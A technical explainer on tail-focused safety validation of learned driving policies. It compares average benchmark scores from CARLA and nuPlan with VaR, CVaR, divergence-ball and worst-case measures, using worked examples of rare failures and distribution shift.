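# Tail-focused validation of learned driving policies under shifted conditions

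## Learned driving policies, average scores and measures of the tail

A learned driving policy is a trained model that chooses a vehicle's steering and speed from sensor data or a description of the scene. It is one part of an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. Those conditions, such as the types of road, weather and speeds the system is built for, make up its operational design domain. Before a policy reaches a public road, developers test it in many simulated drives and usually summarise the results as an average. But the serious harm comes from a small share of drives, and the road never quite matches the simulator. Roboticists have therefore borrowed measures from finance that score a policy by its worst results. Whether these scores predict behaviour under changed conditions better than averages do depends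 first on what each measures.

### What a policy does and how people test it

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) studies camera-based policies that take in an image, a cloud of laser distance readings, the car's speed and a navigation command. These policies output either steering, throttle and brake values or a short series of points that a simple controller then follows. Other policies do not use sensor data. The policy in *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) is a small neural network that turns a bird's-eye map of the scene's true layout into controls. Researchers call such policies "privileged" because no real car perceives its surroundings perfectly.

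Engineers train driving policies by imitation learning, reinforcement learning, or a mix of the two. In imitation learning, the model copies recorded driving. In reinforcement learning, it drives in a simulator and receives a reward. Jaeger and colleagues, for example, reward progress along the route, cut the reward for faults such as speeding, and end the drive at a collision. With either method, nobody writes down the rules that the car will follow. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that networks with millions of weights are generally too large for mathematical proofs of their behaviour, so engineers have to run them and observe what they do.

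An open-loop test feeds the policy a recorded drive and compares its outputs with what the human driver did. nuPlan, a benchmark that draws on 1,300 hours of driving in four cities, includes an open-loop test in which the policy repeatedly proposes a path for the next eight seconds and the software measures how far that path strays from the human's. The simulated car follows the recording whatever the policy proposes. In a closed-loop test, the policy's output moves the car, so a small drift changes the situation the policy faces next. nuPlan has a non-reactive closed-loop test, in which all other road users replay the recording, and a reactive one, in which other vehicles adjust their speed by a simple car-following rule but pedestrians still replay the recording.

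The two kinds of test can give very different results. Aich and colleagues explain why with an example in which a merge to the left and a merge to the right can be equally far from the recorded path, even though only one ends in a collision. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) report in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that, on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, two planners scored 83 and 84 in open-loop tests but 55 and 92 in reactive closed-loop tests. Scores of the worst outcomes make most sense for closed-loop drives, where errors have consequences. A "run" is one drive through a scenario, simulated or real, that ends in a score or a cost.

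### From runs to an average

CARLA is a driving simulator with a public leaderboard that ranks policies on fixed routes. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the driving score of route $i$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes, $R_i$, times an infraction penalty $P_i$ between 0 and 1. The headline figure is the mean over all $N$ routes:

$$DS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i P_i, \qquad P_i = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_{ij}}$$

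Here $n_{ij}$ counts the infractions of type $j$ on route $i$, and $c_j$ is a severity coefficient: 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for another vehicle, 0.60 for a static object, 0.40 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes its route but hits one pedestrian scores 50, the same as a car that finishes and runs four stop signs without hitting anyone. On a benchmark of 36 routes, such as the one Jaeger and colleagues use, a policy that drives 35 routes perfectly and hits one pedestrian while completing the last averages 98.6 out of 100.

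The form of the penalty matters as much as the coefficients. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplied the score by a fixed factor, such as 0.6 for a collision with a vehicle. Participants found that they could score higher by ending a route early, so CARLA changed the formula in March 2025. Under the old rule, a policy that hits one vehicle in every tenth of the route would have scored about 0.6 for finishing and 7.2 for stopping after a fifth of the way. Under the new rule, it would score 12.5 for finishing and 8.3 for stopping at the same point.

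nuPlan's closed-loop score starts from fifteen-second scenarios. Dauner and colleagues write the score of one scenario as

$$\text{score} = \prod_{m\in M} s_m \times \frac{\sum_{w\in W} k_w s_w}{\sum_{w\in W} k_w}$$

where each sub-score $s$ lies between 0 and 1. The first group, $M$, works as a set of gates. A collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist that the planner should have prevented sets the whole product to zero, and so does leaving the drivable area, driving more than six metres against oncoming traffic, or covering less than a fifth of the distance the human covered. Hitting a single cone halves the score. The second group, $W$, is a weighted average of time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), keeping to the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). The final score is the mean over scenarios, usually on a scale of 0 to 100, and *Mosaic* (2026) still describes this arrangement as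 the current one.

The gates do make this average respond to failures. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the metrics even favour cautious planners over ones that imitate people. But for an otherwise perfect planner, scoring zero in one more scenario per hundred lowers the average by only one point, the same as making about 3% less progress in every scenario. The score also doesn't reflect severity, since running down a pedestrian and failing to move off both score zero. nuPlan's software records the intensity of each at-fault collision in a histogram but doesn't use it in the score.

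Some of the zeros are also artefacts. The planner receives only the objects that the recording car had detected by that moment, so a vehicle can appear right in front of the simulated car, as Dauner and colleagues note. A score based on the worst runs would give such artefacts more weight than the average does.

### Four kinds of shift

A shift is any difference between the conditions of the test and those in which the policy later drives. Some shifts are changes in physical parameters, such as road friction, the delay before the brakes respond, or noise in the steering actuator. nuPlan moves every car with one fixed controller and one "kinematic bicycle" model, which treats the car as two wheels rolling without slip. The model leaves out friction, so a nuPlan score applies to a car that never skids.

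Places and traffic differ too. A policy trained in Boston may have to drive in Singapore, where cars keep to the left. Traffic can also change on the same map. When Jaeger and colleagues converted an older CARLA benchmark to the newer leaderboard's format, the background cars could drive at up to 80 km/h, two to three times as fast as before, and the task became much harder.

Changes in appearance and sensors include fog, low sun, a dirty lens and a new camera. CARLA's routes cover daylight, sunset, rain, fog and night. Aich and colleagues evaluate their policies in weather and on routes absent from the training data. A privileged policy receives the true scene whatever the light, so its score does not measure the effect of these changes.

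Simulation also misses hazards that nobody put into the simulator. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues test a car among five others on about two kilometres of a Californian motorway. The vehicles start at between 10 and 20 metres per second, and the other drivers behave according to models trained on recorded traffic. The scenario does not include events such as a mattress falling off a lorry.

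Reweighting the tested runs can help correct for the other cases, but not for the mattress. A likelihood ratio is the frequency of a situation under the new conditions divided by its frequency under the tested ones. If hard braking in the wet makes up 2% of the tested runs and 10% of those on the road, the ratio is 5, and an analyst can count each such run five times. The mattress has a tested frequency of zero, so it has no finite ratio and there are no runs to reweight.

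### Failure probability, VaR, CVaR and the worst case over a set

Let $C$ be the cost of a run, with larger values for worse runs, and let $P$ be the base distribution, from which the test draws its scenarios and disturbances. If higher scores are better, subtraction converts the score to a cost, for instance 100 minus the driving score. The mean cost is $E_P[C]$.

The failure probability is the chance that the cost reaches some threshold $c$:

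$$p_{\text{fail}} = P(C \ge c)$$

O'Kelly and colleagues define a dangerous run by its shortest time to collision, and they note that the probability of such a run is meaningful only to the extent that the base distribution can be estimated from data. *nuPlan-R* (2025), a version of nuPlan with more realistic traffic, adds a "success rate" to the average score. The success rate is the share of scenarios that score above zero, so one minus this rate is a failure probability.

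The other measures look at the tail, the worst small share $\alpha$ of runs. Value at risk (VaR) is the cost that only a share $\alpha$ of runs exceeds, or more exactly the smallest cost that at most that share exceeds:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \inf\{z : P(C \le z) \ge 1-\alpha\}$$

Notation varies between papers. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, label the measure by the share of bad outcomes, while Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, use one minus that share. A "5%" figure in one paper can therefore be a "95%" figure in the other. Vincent and colleagues also repeat a standard criticism that VaR marks where the tail begins but does not measure how bad outcomes get beyond that point.

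Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst share $\alpha$ of runs. Akella and colleagues give it in a form that works for any distribution:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \inf_{z}\; E_P\!\left[z + \frac{\max(0,\,C-z)}{\alpha}\right]$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary mean, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst cost possible under $P$. Many texts use a shortcut, the mean of all costs at or above the VaR, which works when costs vary smoothly. But many driving runs share exactly the same score, and Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, showed that definitions of the tail average that agree for smooth losses can differ when the loss distribution has jumps. The remedy, which *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* calls splitting the atom, is to count only part of the group of runs at the boundary. The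 analyst sorts the runs, takes exactly the worst $\alpha N$ of them and averages those.

The worst case over a set works differently. The analyst names a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of conditions, each with its own distribution $Q$, and reports the highest mean cost among them:

$$\mathrm{WC}_{\mathcal{Q}}(C) = \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} E_Q[C]$$

If a policy's mean cost is 2 on dry asphalt, 3 on wet asphalt and 9 on packed snow, its worst case over the three is 9, however seldom it snows, because the set doesn't assign probabilities to its members. Akella and colleagues connect tail scores to shifts with a theorem under which CVaR is itself a worst case over a particular set of reweighted versions of $P$. As in the mattress example, the reweighted versions may not include anything to which $P$ gives zero probability.

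### Stress tests and adversarial searches

People use "worst-case evaluation" for both CVaR and the worst case over a set. Control engineers also use "worst case" for the single most severe violation. People also use the phrase for two procedures that serve other purposes.

A stress test runs the policy under deliberately hard or disturbed conditions and reports the average result. interPlan, an extension of nuPlan that *Mosaic* also uses, is a set of highly interactive and unusual scenarios, and a policy's mean on it is a stress-test score. The set's designers decided what counts as hard, and every policy faces the same scenarios. CVaR is computed from whichever cases went worst for the policy being tested, which may include an ordinary left turn. A policy can therefore do well on a stress test and still have a bad tail, or do badly on the stress test without having one. The stress-test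 average also does not measure how often the hard conditions occur.

An adversarial search looks for scenarios or disturbances that make one particular policy fail. Corso and colleagues separate three easily confused tasks. Here $x$ is a sequence of disturbances (such as a pedestrian's steps or sensor noise), $f(x)$ is the resulting drive, and $\psi$ is the set of drives that satisfy the safety requirement. Falsification finds any $x$ for which $f(x)\notin\psi$. Most-likely failure analysis finds the failing $x$ with the highest probability density $p(x)$. Failure probability estimation estimates the total probability of all failing $x$.

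Only the last of these gives one of the four measures defined above. Finding a failure by search proves that it can happen in the simulator and may show an engineer what to repair. It does not show how common such failures are, and the number found depends partly on the search method and how long it ran. Even the probability of the most likely failure is a poor guide to the total probability of failure, because one policy may have a single likely way to crash and another ten thousand slightly less likely ones.

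The term "adaptive stress testing" adds to the confusion. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes it as a search for the most likely failure, which is not a stress test in the sense used here. According to the same paper, falsification methods tend to settle on one failure and leave the rest unexplored.

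### Two policies, two verdicts

A small example shows how far average scores and tail measures can diverge. Two policies each drive the same 1,000 scenarios. Policy A receives a penalty of 1 in each of 990 runs and 100 in each of the other 10. Policy B receives a penalty of 2 in each of 950 runs and 10 in each of the other 50. Policy A might be smooth and brisk but occasionally crash badly, while B might be a little slow and occasionally scrape something.

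| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.99 | 2.40 | A |
| Share of runs costing 10 or more | 1% | 5% | A |
| Share of runs costing 100 or more | 1% | 0% | B |
| VaR at 5% | 1 | 2 | A |
| CVaR at 5% | 20.8 | 10 | B |
| Costliest single run | 100 | 10 | B |

The CVaR at 5% is the average cost of a policy's worst 50 runs. Policy A's worst 50 are its ten crashes and forty ordinary runs, which gives (10 × 100 + 40 × 1) / 50 = 20.8. Policy B's are its fifty scrapes, which average 10. For policy A, the general formula with $z = 1$ also gives 1 + (0.01 × 99) / 0.05 = 20.8. The shortcut of averaging all costs at or above the VaR fails for policy A because its VaR is 1 and every run has a cost of at least 1, so the result is the plain mean of 1.99. Averaging only the costs strictly above the VaR would give 100.

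VaR at 5% agrees with the mean here, but only because Policy A's crashes make up 1% of its runs, which is too few to affect a 5% threshold. VaR would stay at 1 even if each crash were scored as a million.

### What the analyst has to choose

Computing any of these numbers requires choosing the severity weights, the cost scale, the share $\alpha$ and the base distribution. Changing any one of these choices can reverse the ranking of the two policies.

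The comparison depends on the severity weights, and the weight of 100 for a crash was a choice. With everything else unchanged, a crash weight below 46 makes policy A better on both the mean and the CVaR, and a crash weight above 141 makes policy B better on both. Between those values, each policy is better on one measure. Real benchmarks use rather flat weights. On an otherwise perfect CARLA route, hitting a pedestrian deducts 50 points and running a stop sign deducts 20, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. If policy A's crashes were only 2.5 times as bad as policy B's scrapes, they would have a weight of 25 each, and A's CVaR would fall to 5.8, well below B's.

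The scale used to add up costs has a similar effect. If the analyst takes base-10 logarithms, so that each tenfold increase in harm counts as one step, policy A's CVaR at 5% becomes 0.4 and policy B's becomes 1, so A wins on the tail as well. With squared costs, B wins even on the mean, at 8.8 against 101. Rescaling can't change which policy has the lower VaR as long as it preserves the order of the costs. nuPlan's cap is an extreme case of the problem. No scenario can score below zero, so if a planner fails in 2% of scenarios, its CVaR at 2% or less has the same maximum value as for any other planner that fails at least as often.

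Policy B has a lower CVaR than policy A for every $\alpha$ below 59%, so the choice of $\alpha$ below that level does not change their order. Their order by VaR flips at 1%, because policy A's VaR jumps to 100 below that level. The order by CVaR can also flip within the usual range of $\alpha$. Suppose policy C has a cost of 300 in one run out of 1,000 and a cost of 1 in every other run. Its CVaR at 5% is 6.98, which is better than B's 10, but at 1% it is 30.9, which is much worse than B's. A large $\alpha$ averages a rare disaster with many ordinary runs, while a small $\alpha$ leaves few runs to average, only ten in this example at 1%.

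The base distribution is the least visible choice because it is usually implicit in the list of scenarios. nuPlan's challenge draws on 14 of about 70 scenario types, and the standard validation set takes up to 100 scenarios of each, regardless of how common they are in traffic. If the situation in which policy A fails had come up in 4 of the 1,000 runs instead of 10, with policy B's results unchanged, A's CVaR would be 8.92 and A would do better on both measures. If it had come up in 15 runs, A's mean would be 2.49 and B would do better on both. A shift makes the same kind of change after the test, when the scores are no longer recomputed.

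Whether policy B has the better tail therefore depends on the cost function, the level and the set of scenarios, as well as on the policy. The question of whether tail scores are worth having can mean two things. The first is whether a tail score bounds later performance. For example, if policy B has a CVaR of 10 at the 5% level, does its average cost stay at or below 10 after the friction, traffic or weather changes, and how large a change does this hold for? The answer depends largely on the mathematics and on whether its assumptions hold.

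The other question is whether ranking policies by their CVaR in the test matches their order of performance under the new conditions more closely than ranking them by mean does. Answering it requires experiments. A usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. A score that ranks policies correctly may still put no limit on their costs, and a cap that holds for every policy may be too far above the actual costs to help in choosing between them.

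## When a tail score limits the loss under a shift

Policy B has a CVaR of 10 at the 5% level. This is also the largest average loss B can have after a shift, provided the shift only changes how often the tested situations occur, makes none of them more than 20 times as common, and leaves the loss in each one unchanged. In general, CVaR at level α equals the largest average loss over all distributions whose likelihood ratio to the tested one is at most 1/α. This is the dual form of CVaR, and it is the main theoretical reason for scoring policies by their tails.

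### CVaR as a worst average

Let $P$ be the tested distribution, $Q$ the new one and $L$ the likelihood ratio between them. The average cost under $Q$ is the average over the tested runs with each run counted $L$ times, so $E_Q[C] = E_P[L\,C]$. The ratio can't be negative, and it must average 1 under $P$, because the new probabilities also add up to 1. With a cap of $1/\alpha$ on the ratio, the dual form is

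$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max_L\left\{E_P[L\,C] \;:\; 0 \le L \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\; E_P[L]=1\right\}$$

To see why, suppose an opponent chooses the weights to make the average loss as high as possible. With 1,000 runs and α at 10%, each run starts with a thousandth of the total weight, and the opponent can raise that to at most a hundredth. The opponent does best by giving a hundredth to each of the 100 runs with the highest losses, which leaves no weight for the other 900. The weighted average is then the plain average loss of the worst 100 runs, which is the CVaR at 10%.

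A short calculation confirms that no other weights do better. Pick any threshold $z$. A run's cost is never more than $z$ plus whatever the run costs beyond $z$, and no weight exceeds $1/\alpha$, so

$$E_Q[C] \;\le\; z + E_P[L\max(0,\,C-z)] \;\le\; z + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}E_P[\max(0,\,C-z)]$$

This bound holds for every $z$, including the one that minimizes the right-hand side, and that minimum is CVaR by definition. VaR gives no such bound, since Policy A's VaR at 5% is 1, which is below its average cost even before any shift.

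The idea comes from finance. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, listed four properties a risk measure should have and showed that methods based on sets of scenarios produce measures with all four. Rockafellar, Uryasev and Zabarankin, in *Generalized Deviations in Risk Analysis*, give the set of allowed weightings for CVaR, with the same limits of 0 and 1/α, and credit the result to Föllmer and Schied. They treat each weighting as an alternative probability model that an analyst might want to consider. Distributionally robust optimisation, the study of decisions that perform well under the worst distribution in a set, uses the same construction.

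### Policies A and B under a common shift

Suppose each policy's bad runs become ten times as common. Policy A now crashes in 10% of its runs, so its mean cost is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9. Policy B scrapes something in half of its runs, and its mean cost is 6.0. These means exactly equal the policies' CVaR values at 10% because each policy has only two possible costs. If the ordinary runs varied in cost, the opponent would also discard the lowest-cost ones, and the CVaR would exceed the mean under a shift that only made failures more common.

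If bad runs become $t$ times as common, the means are

$$m_A(t) = 1 + 0.99\,t, \qquad m_B(t) = 2 + 0.4\,t$$

The two lines cross where $t$ is about 1.7. A has the lower loss below that point, and B has the lower loss above it. The order by CVaR reverses at a level of 59% for the same reason, since 1/0.59 is about 1.7. If bad runs are only 1.5 times as common on the road as in the simulator, A is still the better choice (2.49 against 2.60), even though B has less than half of A's CVaR at 5%. A 5% level allows for a twentyfold increase in bad runs, and a developer who expects a mild shift has little reason to accept a higher loss for that much protection.

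### Divergence balls

A cap on the ratio controls the single most extreme change in frequency. Another approach is to control the overall amount of change by allowing every distribution within some distance of $P$. Such a set is a "divergence ball". The chi-square ball of size $k$ contains every $Q$ for which $E_P[(L-1)^2] \le k$, and its worst average cost is

$$\sup_Q E_Q[C] = E_P[C] + \sqrt{k\,\mathrm{Var}_P(C)}$$

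A shift raises the mean loss by the average of $(L-1)$ times the difference between a run's loss and the original mean. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this increase is at most √k times the standard deviation of the loss. The shift reaches this limit when $L-1$ is proportional to that difference, which moves weight from runs with below-average loss to runs with above-average loss.

If $k$ is large enough, the formula gives the runs with the lowest loss a negative weight, which is impossible for a frequency. *Computing lower expectations with respect to total variation distance and chi-squared divergence* (De Bock, 2026) works out where this happens and what to do then. For a policy with two possible losses, the formula holds until $k$ reaches the number of ordinary runs divided by the number of bad ones, which is 99 for A and 19 for B. Past that point, the worst average is the loss of a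 bad run. At $k = 25$ the formula would give B a mean of 11.1, though none of B's runs has a loss above 10. With more than two possible losses, the solution drops the runs with the lowest loss, one group at a time, and uses the mean and variance of the rest. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that the formula is still a valid upper limit when $k$ is too large for it to be exact, though not a tight one. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) derives a similar expansion for a sample of observed losses.

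The chi-square ball penalizes rare failures more heavily than the ratio cap does. The standard deviation of losses is 9.85 for policy A and 1.74 for B, so B does better under the worst shift once $k$ exceeds just 0.0026. At that size, the worst shift makes A's crashes 1.5 times as common but B's scrapes only 1.2 times as common. Making A's crashes ten times as common takes a ball of size 0.82, while the same increase in B's scrapes takes one of 4.3, because scrapes are more common to begin with and more probability has to move.

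The Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball limits the average logarithm of the ratio, taken under the new distribution. The worst-case distribution weights runs in proportion to $e^{\lambda C}$, so the weights grow exponentially with cost, and a larger ball allows a larger λ. The worst-case average cost usually has no closed formula, but a computer can find it by searching over one number. In finance this quantity is called entropic value at risk, which Vincent and colleagues mention in their review of robust control. For very small shifts the KL distance is about half the chi-square distance, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization* notes that most other divergences also behave like chi-square close to $P$. The two distances differ more for larger shifts, and a ball of size 0.1 lets A's crashes rise from 1% of runs to 4.1% under chi-square and to 8.1% under KL.

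The analyst's choice of ball therefore matters. In *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, Khor and Weng (2025) choose among walking policies for a humanoid robot using a score they describe as a worst case under a KL limit. To keep the computation tractable, they replace the KL distance with an upper bound, the chi-square divergence. Their set is therefore smaller than the KL ball of the same radius, and their worst case can be milder than the worst case over that ball.

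### A range of physical conditions

Analysts often struggle to say what a ball of size 0.1 means on a road. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, complain that researchers choose such sets for mathematical convenience and that the resulting shifts are hard to interpret. A worst case over a parameter range, such as road friction from 0.2 to 0.9, is much easier to explain.

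Because the simulator drives every run again at each setting, this score can capture changes that reweighting can't, such as longer stopping distances in every run. It can also include friction values that the original test never used. However, it requires many more runs and depends on the simulator being accurate at the extremes, where developers usually have the least data. It also doesn't cover changes in parameters that stayed fixed, so a policy that handles all the tested frictions might still fail when traffic gets denser. A divergence ball, by contrast, covers any change in the mix of tested situations, including combinations that nobody specified.

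### Hazards and costs that the test never produced

The ratio cap can't cover hazards that never occurred in testing, such as the mattress. Suppose that untested hazards make up a share $h$ of real runs and that no run can cost more than $M$. If the remaining runs stay within the cap, then

$$E_Q[C] \le (1-h)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) + hM$$

With $h$ at 1% and $M$ at 1,000, B's limit at the 5% level rises from 10 to 19.9, and about half of the new limit comes from the untested hazards. The tests can't provide a value for $h$.

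A shift can also push the mean loss above the limit without adding a new hazard. Suppose worn brakes add 5 to the loss of every run. Policy B's mean becomes 7.4, above its CVaR of 6.0 at the 10% level, although scrapes are no more common than before. Runs with losses of 7 and 15 did not occur in the test, so no weighting of the tested runs can represent them. If the test had included even a few cars with worn brakes, the shift would only have changed how often such runs occur, and the dual form would have covered it. This is a good reason to vary physical parameters within the base distribution as well as test them separately.

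Vincent and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the costs themselves. For each cost level, they measure how far the share of runs at or below it falls from the simulator to the road, and they take the largest drop. If that drop is at most $d$, then in the worst case the lowest-cost fraction $d$ of runs all end at the maximum cost. De Bock's formula for a total variation ball, which limits how much probability moves in total, gives the same answer when the list of outcomes includes that maximum. The result holds whether the new costs come from familiar situations or from something unfamiliar, such as a mattress. But someone has to supply the maximum, because without one a tiny chance of an enormous cost could push the mean past any limit. Vincent and colleagues also allow for the error from using a limited number of runs.

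With $d$ at 5% and a maximum of 100, A's worst mean is 6.94 and B's is 7.30, so A is ahead again. A 5% share of disasters raises both policies' means by about the same amount, and A starts from the lower average.

| Shifts allowed | Worst mean for A | Worst mean for B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 | 2.40 |
| No situation more than 1.5 times as common | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| No situation more than 10 times as common | 10.9 | 6.0 |
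| Chi-square ball of size 0.1 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| KL ball of size 0.1 | 9.0 | 3.4 |
| Any 5% of runs can end at a cost of 100 | 6.94 | 7.30 |

### Small changes that multiply

The likelihood ratio of a whole drive is the product of the ratios at each step. Katdare, Liu and Driggs Campbell (2021), in *Off Environment Evaluation Using Convex Risk Minimization*, use this product to predict a robot's performance in one environment from runs in another. Their error bound grows exponentially with the length of the run, and in practice they limit runs to about 100 steps.

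Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved a step-by-step version of the dual form. An opponent can change the probabilities at every step, as long as the factors by which it changes them multiply to no more than a budget η along any run. The highest mean loss it can cause equals the original model's CVaR at level 1/η. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) gives an example with α at 0.1, where the opponent uses the whole tenfold budget on one move to raise the chance of a bad transition from 0.1 to 1. The mean loss in the altered model is 10, the same as the CVaR in the original.

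The same budget has to cover every step of a drive. A fifteen-second run in steps of a tenth of a second has 150 steps, so a tenfold budget allows a change of only about 1.5% at each step. If the simulator is off by 2% per step, the ratio for the whole run can reach 1.02 to the power of 150, or 19.5, just under the limit of 20 that a 5% level covers. At 3% per step it can reach 84, well over that limit.

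These ratios are for runs in which every step goes the way that has become more likely, and such runs are extremely rare. Suppose that each step has two equally likely outcomes and the shift makes one of them 2% more common and the other 2% less. The ratio can still reach 19.5, and the cap then puts A's worst mean at 20.3. But the chi-square distance for the full run is only $1.0004^{150} - 1$, or about 0.06, which gives a worst mean of 4.4. The chi-square ball therefore describes many small, partly cancelling errors far better than the ratio cap does. It loses this advantage when an error always pushes the same way in the same situation, such as when the simulator's brakes are consistently too strong, because the errors don't cancel.

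### Choosing α by the smallest group that matters

All of these limits depend on a number that the team must set before it knows the shift. Acerbi and Tasche proved that CVaR changes continuously with α, so a slightly wrong α doesn't cause the sudden jumps that VaR can show. But a badly wrong α can make the limit fail. If the team picks 5% and A's crashes become 40 times as common, A's mean is 40.6, above the supposed limit of 20.8. Khor and Weng find $k$ just as hard to set and suggest relying on what is already known about how faithful the simulator is.

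Li and colleagues offer a more concrete way to choose α. They measure a prediction model's average loss in the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data. No case can be more than 1/α times as common in such a group as in the full data, so this is the dual form again. They set α by the size of the smallest group they want to protect. In a dataset on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they want good predictions for patients aged 50 or over of every race, and the smallest of these groups is 5% of the data. A driving team could do the same with, for instance, rural roads at night in the rain.

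They also restrict what the opponent can choose. The analyst names some attributes, such as age and race, and works out the expected loss for each combination. The worst subpopulation can then be selected only by those combinations. For a driving policy, the attributes might be weather and road type. Suppose 100 of A's 1,000 runs were in the rain and all ten crashes happened there. The rainy runs average 10.9, so the worst 5% slice by weather also averages 10.9, compared with 20.8 if the crashes could be picked out one by one. If the crashes had nothing to do with the weather, every slice would average 1.99. The limit of 10.9 is safe only if the average cost within each kind of weather stays as it was in the test. A change in something the analyst didn't name, such as more cyclists, can push the loss above that limit.

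When nobody can agree on α, the analyst can use Li and colleagues' method, which fixes the highest acceptable loss and finds the smallest subpopulation size at which the worst case still meets it. If a subpopulation can be any selection of individual runs and the highest acceptable mean is 5, A passes for every subpopulation of at least 25% of the runs and B for every one of at least 13%, so B can tolerate the larger shift. If the limit is 2.5, the figures are 66% for A and 80% for B, so A can tolerate the larger shift. The team doesn't have to guess the shift in advance, but someone still has to decide whether 13% is small enough.

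### Why a valid limit can rank policies wrongly

Suppose that 5% of the test runs took place in narrow streets, that B scraped something in all of them, and that A's ten crashes all happened elsewhere. The developer then sends both policies to an old town where half the driving is in narrow streets, which makes those runs ten times as common. This is within the cap for a 10% level. Policy B's mean loss rises to 6.0, while policy A's falls to 1.52 because the places where it crashes have become rarer. Neither mean exceeds its limit, which is 6.0 for B and 10.9 for A, but a developer who had picked the policy with the lower CVaR would have picked B, whose mean loss in the old town is about four times A's.

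The mathematics is correct, but each policy's CVaR assumes the shift that is worst for that policy. Those shifts differ for A and B, whereas both policies face the same shift in the old town. The limits of 10.9 on A's loss and 6.0 on B's therefore don't determine which policy will have the higher loss there. Khor and Weng argue that worst-case averages rank policies at least as well as plain averages do, but this doesn't follow from the dual form.

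Some conditions are also hard for every policy. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), which tests medical prediction models on different groups of patients, notes that the best achievable score differs between groups, which makes a "worst case" hard to define. Even an excellent driver needs a long distance to stop on sheet ice. If ice is the worst condition for every candidate policy, their worst-case scores may mostly reflect the ice, and a policy's avoidable mistakes in ordinary traffic won't affect the comparison.

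To get a guaranteed ranking, an analyst can apply the dual form to the difference between the two policies' losses. The analyst runs both policies on the same scenarios, subtracts A's loss from B's in each one, and takes the CVaR of the differences. If the result is zero or less, B's average loss is no higher than A's under every shift within the cap. In the narrow-streets example, the CVaR at 10% is 5.0 for B's loss minus A's and 8.9 for A's minus B's. Both are positive, so B is worse by 5.0 on average under one allowed shift, and A is worse by 8.9 under another. Choosing between them therefore requires some knowledge of which shift to expect.

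## Estimating rare failures from a limited number of runs

The comparisons of policies A and B have so far treated their costs as known. In practice a developer has only a sample of runs, and the rarer bad runs are, the less the developer can learn about them from that sample. If a policy's true failure probability is $q$, the chance that it drives $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-q)^n$, which falls to 5% when $q$ is about $3/n$. So after 1,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still 0.3%. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 takes 300,000 runs without a failure, and a policy whose true failure rate is half that limit has only a 22% chance of achieving this.

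Estimating a failure rate takes even more runs than bounding it. If a policy fails with probability $p$, the share of failures in $n$ runs has a typical relative error of $\sqrt{(1-p)/(np)}$. Achieving a relative error of $r$ therefore takes about $1/(p r^2)$ runs, as O’Kelly and colleagues point out. For a rate of one in 100,000 and an error of 10%, that is ten million runs. With 1,000 runs, the estimate is zero 99% of the time. An estimate of zero has a tiny absolute error, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. For this reason, *Safe Start* (2026), which deals with decisions under extreme risks, uses relative error to evaluate estimates.

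These figures count independent runs, and near-copies of a scenario add little evidence. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of scenarios in which only 4 were distinct. Another 48 differed from those 4 only in objects that did not affect the car's driving.

### When a tail score ranks policies worse than the mean

A CVaR at 1% estimated from 1,000 runs is very noisy because it averages only the ten worst runs. Policy C has one disaster per 1,000 runs on average, and its true CVaR is 30.9. But a fresh set of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing no disaster, in which case the estimate is 1, the cost of an ordinary run. It has an 18% chance of containing exactly two disasters, in which case the estimate is 60.8.

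This noise can make a tail score worse than the mean at ranking policies, even if both would give the right order with unlimited runs. For example, a new policy D has the same crash cost as policy A, 100, but it crashes in 1.2% of runs instead of 1%, and its ordinary runs have a cost of 2 instead of 1. A has a lower true mean cost (1.99 against 3.18) and a lower true CVaR at 5% (20.8 against 25.5), and it stays better if a shift makes crashes ten times as common for both.

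If each policy drives 1,000 randomly drawn runs, A will have about 10 crashes and D about 12, but each number typically varies by about three. D has the better CVaR whenever A crashes more often than D, which is about 30% of the time. The mean also includes the gap of 1 between their ordinary runs, so A would need about ten more crashes than D to fall behind on the mean, which happens less than 1% of the time. Each policy would have to drive about 10,000 runs for the CVaR to rank them correctly 95% of the time.

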